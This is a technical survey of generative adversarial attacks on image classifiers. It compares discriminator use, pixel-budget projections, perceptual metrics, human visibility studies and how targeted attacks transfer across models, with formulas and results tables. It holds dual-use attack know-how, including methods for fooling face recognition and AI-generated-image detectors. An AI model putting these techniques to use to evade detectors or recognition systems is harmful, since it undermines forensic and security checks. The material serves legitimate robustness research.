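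| Surrogate → victim | TTP | DRA | TTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 41.24% | 87.70% | 95.13% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 76.54% | 62.16% | 88.96% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 64.54% | 75.14% | 70.13% |
| VGG-19 → SqueezeNet | 14.18% | 74.96% | 31.68% |

The 95.13% reported in the paper's abstract is the best transfer result of all. Across all 18 surrogate–victim pairs, TTAA had the highest rate on 14 and DRA on the other four. When the generators trained on paintings instead of photos, TTAA beat TTP on 17 of 18 pairs. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, for example, it reached 65.23% against TTP's 51.74%. However, three animal classes are a narrow sample of ImageNet's 1,000, and results could differ for objects.

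To see what each part contributed, Wang and colleagues trained generators with the label loss alone, then added the feature loss and finally the random squares. Success rose at each step on all three pairs they tried, and they describe the gain from the feature loss as significant. They show the results only as a bar chart, without exact values. The chart's scale stops at 80%, well below the 95.13% for one of the same pairs, so they probably trained these generators on paintings.

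This is decent evidence that a discriminator can improve transfer when it rewards target-class features. But Wang and colleagues didn't try a simpler feature loss, such as the distance between two feature maps, so the improvement may not come from the adversarial training. They also didn't measure how the images looked.

### Does a realism discriminator help under a pixel bound?

The discriminator helps most clearly when the limit on visible change is loose or absent. In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) trained a generator to alter face photos so that a face recognition system would match them to the wrong person or to nobody. They limited the perturbation with a penalty on its L2 norm, much as AdvGAN does, and added a discriminator to keep the faces realistic. *AdvBiom* (2023) tests a generator of the same design without the discriminator and reports unwanted artifacts in the faces,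 though it gives only example pictures and no measurements.

*Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) measures the discriminator's effect on image similarity in an attack with no pixel bound. The attack adjusts the weights of a pretrained image generator until the picture misleads a classifier. Average similarity to the original was 91.6 with the full loss and 71.0 without the discriminator term. Removing the term that directly rewards a faithful copy lowered it only to 87.1.

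A hard bound on the perturbation already limits how much the generator can degrade the image, which leaves less for a discriminator to correct. AdvGAN's comparison of losses on MNIST used a fixed perturbation budget, but it measured only attack success, not visual realism.

The most direct removal test comes from Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*. They wanted people to be able to alter their own photos before posting them, so that face recognition systems couldn't use them. Their generator is based on AdvGAN++, a later version of AdvGAN, and its loss penalises pixel changes above a threshold. They trained it with and without the discriminator at the same threshold of 0.1:

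| Measure | With discriminator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the recogniser used in training | 98% | 98% |
| Success on an unseen recogniser | 99% | 97% |
| Success on the first recogniser after blurring | 87% | 59% |
| Training time per epoch | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

Merrigan and Smeaton conclude that the discriminator is an unnecessary burden when the aim is imperceptible noise. Training was also steadier without it, and they could raise the learning rate tenfold. But the blurring result favours the discriminator, and they don't explain why. Blurring removes fine detail, so perhaps the discriminator had led the generator to produce smoother patterns that survive blurring. With one result for each version, the difference could also be due to chance.

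They also found that the discriminator gave every image, altered or not, a probability of about 0.5. They infer that it hadn't learned to detect alterations and so couldn't have trained the generator to hide them. That is plausible, but GAN theory also predicts an output of 0.5 after successful training. The discriminator's outputs from early in training would help distinguish the two explanations.

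Without the discriminator, the images quickly got worse as the threshold rose. This fits the results from the loosely bounded attacks. The discriminator becomes more useful as the limit loosens, because a tight limit already prevents most of the visible damage.

Even this test used a penalty instead of a hard clip, and faces instead of ImageNet photos, so the comparison that AdvGAN's human study lacked is still missing. A discriminator could make a difference even at a strict budget such as 16/255. A change of 16 is easier to notice in a clear sky than in grass, for example, but the budget allows it in both.

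### The reasons for leaving it out

In *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021) give two of the usual reasons for dropping the discriminator. They argue that it is redundant if the perturbation is tiny, because people won't notice the change whether or not a network can. They add that adversarial training only makes images hard for the discriminator to tell apart, which doesn't guarantee that people will find them hard to tell apart.

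Their other stated reason is unstable training. They ran AdvGAN as an untargeted attack against five classifiers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 90.4% to 16.0% and DenseNet-121's from 86.3% to 10.8%, but didn't change the accuracy of ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 or MobileNetV2.

Lu and colleagues see these failures as a sign that GAN-based attacks are unstable. But in the three failed cases, the altered photos scored 1.0 on SSIM, a similarity measure on which 1 means identical, so the generator had apparently learned to change almost nothing. The attack loss, the only one that pushes AdvGAN to change a photo, was evidently too weak, and different loss weights might have fixed this. Lu and colleagues' own attack worked on all five classifiers, but it also differs from AdvGAN in its attack loss and in how it places the perturbation, so the comparison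 doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, TTP, M3D and TTAA all clip the generator's output to the budget. Naseer and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also apply a fixed smoothing filter that removes fine-grained noise. They present the clipping as the way to keep changes small. It probably also made a realism discriminator unnecessary for them. This is an inference, but Lu and colleagues make the same argument explicitly.

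The conflict between the discriminator and target features is also an inference. Wang and colleagues never mention it as a reason for their design. Perturbations that transfer well seem to need features of the target class, such as faint feather patterns for an owl. A realism discriminator trained on ordinary dog photos would flag feathers on a dog as tampering, so adding them would reduce the generator's targeting loss but increase its realism loss.

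Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured a conflict of this kind in a GAN that creates whole images from scratch. At each training step they computed the gradient of the ordinary GAN loss and the gradient of the attack loss, and then the cosine of the angle between them:

cos φ = (∇L_GAN · ∇L_attack) / (‖∇L_GAN‖ ‖∇L_attack‖)

A value of 1 means that both losses would move the generator's weights in the same direction, and −1 means that they would move them in opposite directions. For two random directions in a network of this size, the value would almost always be within 0.001 of zero. In a GAN trained from scratch on both losses, the value moved towards −1 as training went on.

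The two losses conflicted much less when Dunn and colleagues first trained the GAN to make realistic images and only then added the attack loss. The attack loss still tended to dominate, and almost all the images misled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic, so they left it out of a random share of the training steps. Their images had no pixel bound. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement for a generator limited to pixel changes of 16/255, where the losses might conflict less because the image has to stay close to the original.

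## How is realism enforced and measured, and what does it cost?

Most targeted generators keep their changes within a budget of 16/255, and people can often see changes of that size. Attacks designed to transfer tend to be more visible than plain PGD at the same budget.

### Clipping and the tanh projection

A generator can propose a change of any size, so something has to bring it within the budget. If the generator proposes a change u to one colour value, clipping cuts it off at the limit ε:

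δ = max(−ε, min(ε, u))

The tanh projection uses a smooth curve instead:

δ = ε · tanh(u/ε)

The value of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so δ can approach ε but never exceed it. With either method, a second clip keeps the finished image's pixel values between 0 and 255.

The two methods train the generator differently. During training, the gradient for each colour value is multiplied by the slope of the function at that point. Here are the results for a budget of 8:

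| Proposed change | After clipping | Slope | After tanh | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.01 |

With clipping, no gradient passes back through a value beyond the limit. If the attack would work better with −8 than with +8 at that point, the generator can't learn this from that value, though it may learn it indirectly because the same weights produce the rest of the image. With tanh, some gradient always passes back, but very little when the proposed change is large.

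Clipping lets an attacker train a generator under one budget and use it under another. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the Zhao group that made M3D) trained GAP, an early generative attack, with budgets from 4 to 32 and tested it at 16. The choice of training budget changed its untargeted success on unseen models by about 25%. They expected matching budgets to do best, but training budgets of 8 to 16 worked best whatever the test budget was. Perhaps a very small training budget leaves too many values clipped and without a gradient, while a very large one makes the generator rely on changes that the later clip removes.

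### Smoothing and perceptual losses

Gaussian smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights fall with distance d in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²) and add up to 1. Smoothing removes changes that alternate from pixel to pixel and keeps broad ones. With simplified weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a row, the changes +8, −8, +8, −8 become zero, while an unbroken run of +8 stays at +8. Smoothing a perturbation can't push it over the budget ε, because an average of values between −ε and ε is also in that range.

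The gradient passes back through the same filter, so the generator learns little from fine noise and more from patterns several pixels wide. These patterns aren't always harder to see, since a broad blotch on a clear sky may be more obvious than fine grain of the same strength.

A perceptual loss adds a penalty for visible differences to the training objective:

L = L_target + λ · d(x, x′)

Unlike clipping, which has no effect on changes within the budget, this penalty discourages even small changes. Its gradient depends on the measure d. If d is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the penalty pushes each value back in proportion to how far it has moved, regardless of its position in the image. If d compares features inside a neural network, the penalty is strongest for changes that disturb those features. Like AdvGAN's hinge loss, a perceptual loss discourages large changes without ruling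 them out. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds that attacks usually become more complex and less modular when they use perceptual or generative models to hide their changes.

### What PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID measure

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the simplest of the common quality scores. With colour values from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

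where MSE is the mean squared change. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. If every value changes by the full budget ε, the MSE is ε² and the formula becomes −20 · log₁₀ ε:

| Budget | PSNR if every value changes by the full budget |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (AdvGAN's human study) | 40 dB |
| 8/255 | 30 dB |
| 16/255 | 24 dB |

These are the lowest scores possible within each budget, and doubling the budget lowers the score by 6 dB.

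*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) points out that PSNR is basically an L2 measure. It measures the total size of a change but not its location or pattern. Brightening a whole photo by 16 gives 24 dB, and so does adding random noise of ±16, although the brighter photo would look normal.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

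Here μ is the mean of each window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Random noise of ±16/255 that leaves the average brightness unchanged lowers SSIM to about 0.19 in a patch of perfectly even sky, but only to about 0.95 in a patch of grass whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2. PSNR is 24 dB in both patches, so SSIM comes closer to what people notice. However, SSIM can miss smooth changes. Brightening a mid-grey patch by 16/255 still gives an SSIM of 0.99.

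Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a pretrained network and compares their features at several layers l:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ_{h,w} ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(x′))‖²

The features fₗ are normalised, the sums run over the H × W positions in each layer, and the weights wₗ come from human judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference. LPIPS can reflect differences in texture and shape that pixel measures don't capture. But adversarial images are made to disturb the features of neural networks, so LPIPS may be too high for a change that people can't see. An attacker who optimises against LPIPS may also find visible changes that it doesn't detect.

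Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. It takes the mean m and covariance C of their features in an Inception classifier:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. Because FID doesn't compare each altered photo with its original, a set could score well even if every dog had turned into a different, realistic dog. It also requires many images, since the usual version estimates a covariance across 2,048 features. FID is useful for detecting attacks that add the same odd pattern to every picture.

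### Can people see a change of 16/255?

Under a budget of 16/255, two identical neighbouring pixels can end up 32 levels apart, which shows most in smooth areas. Faint grain and a recognisable pattern can both fit within the same budget.

The human studies have mixed results, partly because they test different things. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that handle both images and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates would be more informative with the share of clean images that people wrongly called perturbed, because a high share would mean that some of the 42% were lucky guesses.

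The same researchers compared four attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images and had to pick the 20 most suspicious. They were told that half the images were perturbed, but all 40 were adversarial. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each version of M-Attack. Because each person had to pick half the images, the average was fixed at 50%, so these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice each one. They also show that images with the same budget can differ greatly in how suspicious they look.

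In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied UnivIntruder, a targeted attack that adds one fixed pattern per target class to any photo. Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness judged 100 images. With a perturbation of 16/255, nearly all of them rated the images as normal, and they judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of cases. At 32/255 they could usually see it, but called only 32.7% of the images abnormal. People may notice some grain and assume the photo is of poor quality.

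UnivIntruder was less successful with a tighter perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10 classifiers the attack had never used, it reached the target on 71.1% of images at a limit of 16/255, 92.9% at 24/255 and 96.3% at 32/255.

*Hide and Seek* (2022), a much larger study with more than 1,500 responses and over 30,000 labelled images, found that most of the 20 attacks it covered weren't stealthy to human eyes. The 20 included backdoor attacks, which tamper with a model's training data. Visibility depended on the type of perturbation and on the size, quality and content of the photo. By contrast, the workers in Bhattad and colleagues' study couldn't spot iterated gradient attacks at about 13/255. So 16/255 is often visible, but we can't tell from that number alone whether a given image will look wrong.

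### Do attacks that transfer well look worse?

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photos with 23 transfer attacks and plain PGD, all with perturbations limited to 16/255. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and counted any wrong label as a success, so the figures below measure untargeted success, even for TTP, a targeted generator. DI randomly resizes and pads the image at each gradient step. MI adds momentum to the steps. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and CDA is a generator.

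| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 48 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60 | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| TTP | 25.8 | 0.678 | 0.270 | 210 | 97.1% | 64.3% |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 | 99.2% | 82.1% |

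Almost all the transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on image quality, and generator attacks were among the most transferable and also the most visible. CDA's PSNR of 24.2 dB is almost the lowest possible within the budget, so it must change nearly every pixel value by close to the maximum of 16. PGD's 28.1 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 10. CDA's very high FID is consistent with a generator that adds much the same pattern to every photo, and classifiers labelled almost all of its images "harp".

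Ten graduate students also compared the attacks by eye. They judged 3,000 pairs of images, made from ten photos, and found the generative attacks the least stealthy.

Lower image quality doesn't always come with better transfer, though. DI raised success on DenseNet-121 by 19 percentage points over PGD while barely worsening PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. MI did more visible damage than DI and transferred less well. The quality metrics also rank the methods differently. RFA has the best SSIM in the table and nearly the worst PSNR, probably because its changes are large but smooth.

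*SCOOTER* (2025) tested attacks with no pixel bound and, with some exceptions, found no consistent link between how visible an image's alterations were to people and how many models the image misled. This result and that of Zhao and colleagues can both be true, because *SCOOTER* compared images made by the same attack, while Zhao and colleagues compared different attacks. An attack designed for transfer may produce more visible changes overall, even if its most visible images are no more likely to transfer than its subtler ones.

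### A generator with better image quality but weaker transfer

Adversarial images from generators can look at least as good as those from gradient-based attacks. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator called Tricker to alter AI-generated images so that detectors would label them real. Because there are only two classes, real and fake, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same here. Tricker minimises a target loss plus a penalty on RMSE, without a discriminator or an L∞ budget.

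They compared it with MIG and MuMoDIG, two gradient-based attacks designed for transfer and limited to 16/255. The table averages white-box results over four detectors and five sources of AI-generated images:

| Attack | Fakes still detected | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricker | 0.71% | 34.3 | 0.954 | 0.041 | 8.6 |
| MIG | 1.56% | 33.3 | 0.829 | 0.188 | 19.6 |
| MuMoDIG | 0.35% | 36.4 | 0.867 | 0.154 | 15.1 |

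Plain PGD left 2.9% detected, but Awad and colleagues give no image-quality scores for it.

Tricker has the best averages on three of the four quality scores, but the scores vary widely between detectors. MIG's images scored 45.5 dB when it attacked the detector GramNet and 28.0 dB when it attacked RINE, under the same budget. Against GramNet, both gradient attacks beat Tricker on every quality score. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because Tricker's loss rewards small changes, while the other two attacks could use the full budget without penalty and might have succeeded with less.

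Increasing the weight on the RMSE penalty made Tricker less successful. With a small weight, it misled the RINE detector on nearly 99% of images by the third round of training, but with a large weight, its success levelled off at about 82%.

Tricker's images were cleaner, but detectors it hadn't trained on caught 68.0% of them, compared with 51.1% for MuMoDIG, 45.8% for MIG and 90.4% with no attack. JPEG compression also weakened Tricker more. Even on the detector used in training, compression raised the share of Tricker's fakes caught from 0.71% to 32.15%, while MIG's share stayed below 1%. Tricker's smaller changes to the images could plausibly explain these weaknesses, but Awad and colleagues didn't test this.

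Tricker was also faster than rival attacks, taking about 13 milliseconds per image. Training took under 2.5 hours on average. Even with that time included, Tricker was faster overall after 608 to 7,956 images, depending on the detector and the rival attack.

### How much success does a strict perceptual limit cost?

Attacks differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the LPIPS limit. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) kept one attack fixed and changed only that limit. FARE is a forensic test that checks whether an image came from a particular certified generator, and the attacker uses white-box PGD to make it accept images from a different generator. Because the target is a forensic test rather than an object classifier, the success rates might differ for ImageNet labels.

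The L∞ budget was 0.025, or about 6/255, and the images came from variants of the face generator StyleGAN. An attack counted as successful only if FARE accepted the image and its LPIPS distance from the original was below the limit:

| LPIPS limit | Success |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.025 | 0.40% |
| 0.05 | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 5.53% |
| 0.25 | 23.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.10% |
| None | 77.64% |

The pixel budget was always below 8/255, yet a quarter of the attacks that FARE accepted had an LPIPS distance of 0.5 or more. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, PGD averaged only 0.175 with a pixel budget more than twice as large. The studies used different images, and possibly different versions of LPIPS, so a limit such as 0.05 may not be equally strict in both.

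The table probably exaggerates how much requiring realism reduces attack success. PGD was optimized only to lower FARE's suspicion score, and Yao and Juarez used LPIPS to check the results. An attack also optimized to keep LPIPS low would probably succeed more often under the strict limits.

### The extra distortion that targeting needs

Aiming at a chosen class requires a larger change than causing any error, but with white-box access the difference is modest. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured it at four resolutions on photos of vegetable seeds, photos of food and AI-generated pictures. For each resolution they took the classifier that had best resisted untargeted attacks, and found the MSE at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table gives the targeted MSE divided by the untargeted MSE,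 averaged over target classes except in the last column:

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Hardest target at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 3.15 |
| Food | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 | 6.48 |

MSE squares each change, so a ratio of 2.25 means the typical change is only 1.5 times as large. The changes are also small in absolute terms. For food photos at the highest resolution, the targeted attacks needed an MSE of 0.000149, or a PSNR of about 38 dB.

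The ratio fell with resolution for food and mostly fell for seeds, but for the AI-generated pictures it ended higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to the tiny perturbations involved, which make ratios unstable. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the extra cost should vanish as images grow. If an untargeted attack needs an MSE of γ on images with n colour values, a targeted one needs at most

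γ · (1 + 2√(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

where V₀ is the smallest share of all possible images that the classifier assigns to any class. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and V₀ is 1/1,000. The bound is then about 13.5 times γ for images of 64 by 64 pixels and 3.1 times γ for images of 224 by 224.

The proof assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. The same study found that real classes occupy tiny regions of that space, and that their share of it shrinks as resolution rises, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens with real photos. The measurements are better evidence, although they cover only 10 to 30 classes per collection, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

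All these targeted attacks could use the victim model's own gradients, and 38 dB is far above the 24 dB that a budget of 16/255 permits. The large budgets in transfer research therefore seem to be needed mostly to fool unseen models, and much less to make a model predict a chosen class.

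## Why do targeted attacks transfer poorly, and how do generators improve this?

Targeted attacks transfer poorly because the victim model has to make one particular mistake. A change that causes this mistake in one classifier often causes a different mistake in another, or none at all. Generators do better partly because they learn from tens of thousands of photos and so can't depend on the details of any single one. They can still depend on the peculiarities of the surrogate model, so several designs since 2019 change the training loss to reduce this dependence.

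### Why a wrong answer transfers more easily than a chosen one

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog until the surrogate labels it "airplane", then submits it to a victim. The logits in this example are invented:

| Model and image | Dog | Wolf | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, altered photo | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Victim, original photo | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Victim, altered photo | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

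The change moved the victim's output a long way towards "airplane", but the victim now classifies the image as "wolf". This would count as a success in an untargeted attack, where any of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes is acceptable.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found the same pattern in real ImageNet classifiers. They took 100 photos that five classifiers all labelled correctly and hand-picked a target label for each, far in meaning from the true one. When they attacked one classifier without a target, the other four labelled only 5% to 39% of the altered photos correctly. When they used existing targeted attacks, the other classifiers almost never gave the chosen label. Their untargeted attacks changed the images by a root mean square of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than a budget of 16/255 allows.

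They also found that the gradients of different classifiers are at right angles, so the small change that raises the "airplane" score fastest on one classifier does almost nothing to that score on another. However, the classifiers' decision boundaries, where one label changes to another, line up well. Both findings can hold because a gradient only describes tiny changes to an image, and the boundary may be much further away. The aligned boundaries help explain why a photo that leaves one model's "dog" region often leaves another's too.

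Getting unseen models to stop predicting the original class doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that their generator, M3D, and TTP did this about equally often, but M3D reached the target class much more often.

Yang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to overfitting, both to the single image and to the surrogate. An attack on one photo sets about 150,000 colour values so that one network predicts the target label. Many combinations of values will do that, and the optimisation does not favour those that also work on other networks. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, plain PGD produced the target label for 95.67% of images on its surrogate, VGG-19, but for 0.25% on WideResNet-50, a widened version of ResNet-50. Random guessing would produce it 0.1% of the time.

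### GAP: one set of weights for every photo

A generator has to use the same weights for every photo, which makes it hard to overfit to one. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained an early ImageNet generator of this kind, GAP, against a frozen classifier. If the generator's output f(x) exceeds the budget ε, GAP shrinks all of it in proportion:

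δ = f(x) · min(1, ε / ‖f(x)‖∞)

Clipping would flatten only the largest values, while this keeps the whole pattern intact at lower strength. The targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy:

L = log(−log p(t|x′))

The extra logarithm keeps the generator learning from an image for longer. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the target's logit has size 1 − p, so it shrinks as the target's probability p approaches 1. At p = 0.9 it is 0.10. With the extra logarithm it is about 0.95, so training still pushes the generator to raise the classifier's confidence in the target. That probably makes its images transfer better than those from AdvGAN, whose loss stops improving once the target class is narrowly ahead of the others.

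GAP reached the target on 89.1% of images on Inception v3, the classifier it trained against, with a budget of only 10/255, averaged over ten random target classes. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a version that adds one fixed pattern per target to every photo, and it averaged 52.0%. For the target "teapot", the fixed pattern succeeded on 62.2% of images and the perturbations tailored to each image on 90.6%. Adding a GAN discriminator's loss when training fixed patterns made the results worse.

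"Generative Adversarial Perturbations" (GAP) tested transfer only for untargeted attacks. Naseer and colleagues later measured GAP's targeted transfer at 16/255. From VGG-19 to WideResNet, GAP reached the target on 7.78% of images, about 30 times PGD's rate, compared with 98.23% on VGG-19 itself. These results fit the two kinds of overfitting well, since training on many photos had helped a great deal but the generator still depended heavily on the surrogate.

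### CDA: comparing the altered photo with the original

CDA, the generator from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, looks at how far the classifier's answer has moved from its answer on the clean photo. If a and a′ are the logits for the clean and the altered photo and y is the true class, its untargeted version maximises a "relativistic" cross-entropy:

L = CE(a′ − a, y)

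The relativistic loss is meant to give the generator stronger gradients. Suppose the clean logits for dog, cat and airplane are 6, 2 and 0, and the generator has barely changed the photo. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, so the ordinary gradient on the dog logit has size 0.02. The differences a′ − a are close to zero, so softmax gives each class a probability of about one third, and the relativistic gradient has size 0.67. For a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, the new loss raised untargeted success from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121.

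The targeted version is less convincing. For a target t, the published loss is

L = CE(a′, t) + CE(a, y)

The second term depends only on the clean photo and the frozen classifier. The generator can't change either, so the term has no effect on training and the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. From VGG-19 to WideResNet, CDA reached 8.35%, hardly more than GAP. From DenseNet-121, it did clearly better than GAP (46.01% against 34.79%), so either CDA's code differs from the published formula or another part of the training helped.

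### TTP: matching real pictures of the target class

Naseer and colleagues argued that GAP and CDA rely too much on the surrogate's class boundaries, which vary between models. Their generator, TTP, therefore learns from real pictures of the target. The frozen surrogate D processes both the altered photos and the target pictures, and the generator learns to make D's outputs for the two sets match.

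The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the target is "fire truck", and the surrogate gives these probabilities:

| Image | Fire truck | Garbage truck | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real picture of a fire truck | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Altered photo | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy is only 0.02 for the altered photo, so GAP's generator would have little left to correct apart from the extra confidence. The matching loss is 0.48, because a real fire truck also looks somewhat like a garbage truck to the surrogate. TTP asks for these secondary resemblances too. For a batch of N altered photos with outputs pᵢ and N target pictures with outputs qᵢ, the loss is

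L = KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′),  where KL(P′ ‖ Q) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The program pairs photos and target pictures at random, and the generator is never given the picture its output must match. So the best it can do is produce an output that fits the target class in general.

Another loss, L_aug, repeats the comparison for a rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copy of each photo, while the target pictures stay unchanged. This favours patterns that still work after the photo is altered. Naseer and colleagues reason that such patterns will also work on other networks, which process images differently.

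The last loss compares relationships within a batch. It uses cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs, where x′ is an altered photo, x̃′ the altered version of a transformed copy, and t a target picture:

Sˢᵢⱼ = cos(D(x′ᵢ), D(x̃′ⱼ)),  Sᵗᵢⱼ = cos(D(tᵢ), D(tⱼ))

A softmax turns each row of the two tables into probabilities, and L_sim is the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions. L_sim is small when the altered photos resemble one another as much as real fire trucks do. The generator minimises L + L_aug + L_sim, with equal weights.

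One training iteration works like this:

1. The program draws a batch of photos and a batch of target pictures, and makes a transformed copy of each photo.
2. The generator alters the photos and the copies. A small blur and a clip keep each result within 16/255 of its own starting image.
3. The surrogate processes the altered photos, the altered copies and the target pictures.
4. The program computes the three losses, and the optimiser updates the generator's weights. The surrogate doesn't change.

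Naseer and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target. They used 50,000 random ImageNet photos and 1,300 pictures of each target, and made 20 passes through the data.

### What TTP achieved in 2021

The main test covered ten targets, from "goose" to "street sign". For each target, the generator altered 49,950 validation photos from the other 999 classes, with a budget of 16/255. Po-Trip in the table is a gradient-based attack that pulls each image towards the target label and away from the original one. VGG-19 is the surrogate in the first three columns of results, and ResNet-50 in the last:

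| Attack | VGG-19 itself | VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 → WideResNet | ResNet-50 → WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.67% | 0.31% | 0.25% | 1.89% |
| Po-Trip | 99.40% | 4.61% | 2.01% | 15.10% |
| GAP | 98.23% | 16.19% | 7.78% | 61.82% |
| CDA | 98.30% | 16.26% | 8.35% | 69.27% |
| TTP | 98.54% | 45.77% | 32.63% | 78.25% |

All five attacks succeed on more than 95% of images on the surrogate, which says almost nothing about how well they transfer. From VGG-19 to WideResNet, TTP's 32.63% is about four times CDA's rate and 16 times Po-Trip's. (The gradient attacks ran at their default settings, and the 2026 benchmark gives targeted attacks 300 steps.)

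The choice of surrogate matters at least as much as the loss. Even GAP reached 61.82% on WideResNet when it trained on ResNet-50, nearly twice the rate TTP reached when it trained on VGG-19. WideResNet and ResNet-50 belong to the same family, which probably helps. Naseer and colleagues found that, within a family, transfer fell as the difference in size between the two models grew, whichever was larger. For example, perturbations from ResNet-152 worked better on ResNet-50 than on the smaller and weaker ResNet-18.

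Testing on only ten targets doesn't seem to have inflated TTP's success rate much. When the number of targets rose from ten to 100, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP's success on WideResNet fell from 78.25% to 74.61%, while CDA's fell from 69.27% to 51.23%. TTP's success still varied a lot between targets. On VGG-16, it succeeded on 94.9% of images for "hippopotamus" and 56.7% for "grey owl".

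The generator also doesn't need ordinary photos for training. When Naseer and colleagues trained it on paintings, it reached 31.00% from VGG-19 to WideResNet, almost the same as before. It also worked with a surrogate that had no classes because it was trained on unlabelled pictures. In that test, TTP transferred better than GAP and CDA, even though those two were trained with a labelled classifier. This is good evidence that a targeted attack doesn't need the surrogate's class boundaries.

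Training on four surrogates from one family improved transfer further:

| Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | – | 45.77% | 32.63% |
| Four VGG networks | – | 71.41% | 48.03% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.90% | – | 56.80% |
| Four DenseNets | 76.96% | – | 81.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.15% | 81.64% | 78.25% |
| Four ResNets | 90.43% | 94.39% | 92.63% |

Related networks can rely on different clues for the same class. When the target was "snowmobile", a generator trained against DenseNet-121 mostly drew the vehicle's blades, and one trained against DenseNet-169 drew the pine trees behind it. A generator trained to fool both networks needs to draw both clues, so it is more likely to include whatever the victim model uses. Liu and colleagues had already found in 2016 that attacking several models at once let a large proportion of targeted images transfer, including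 to the commercial service Clarifai.com.

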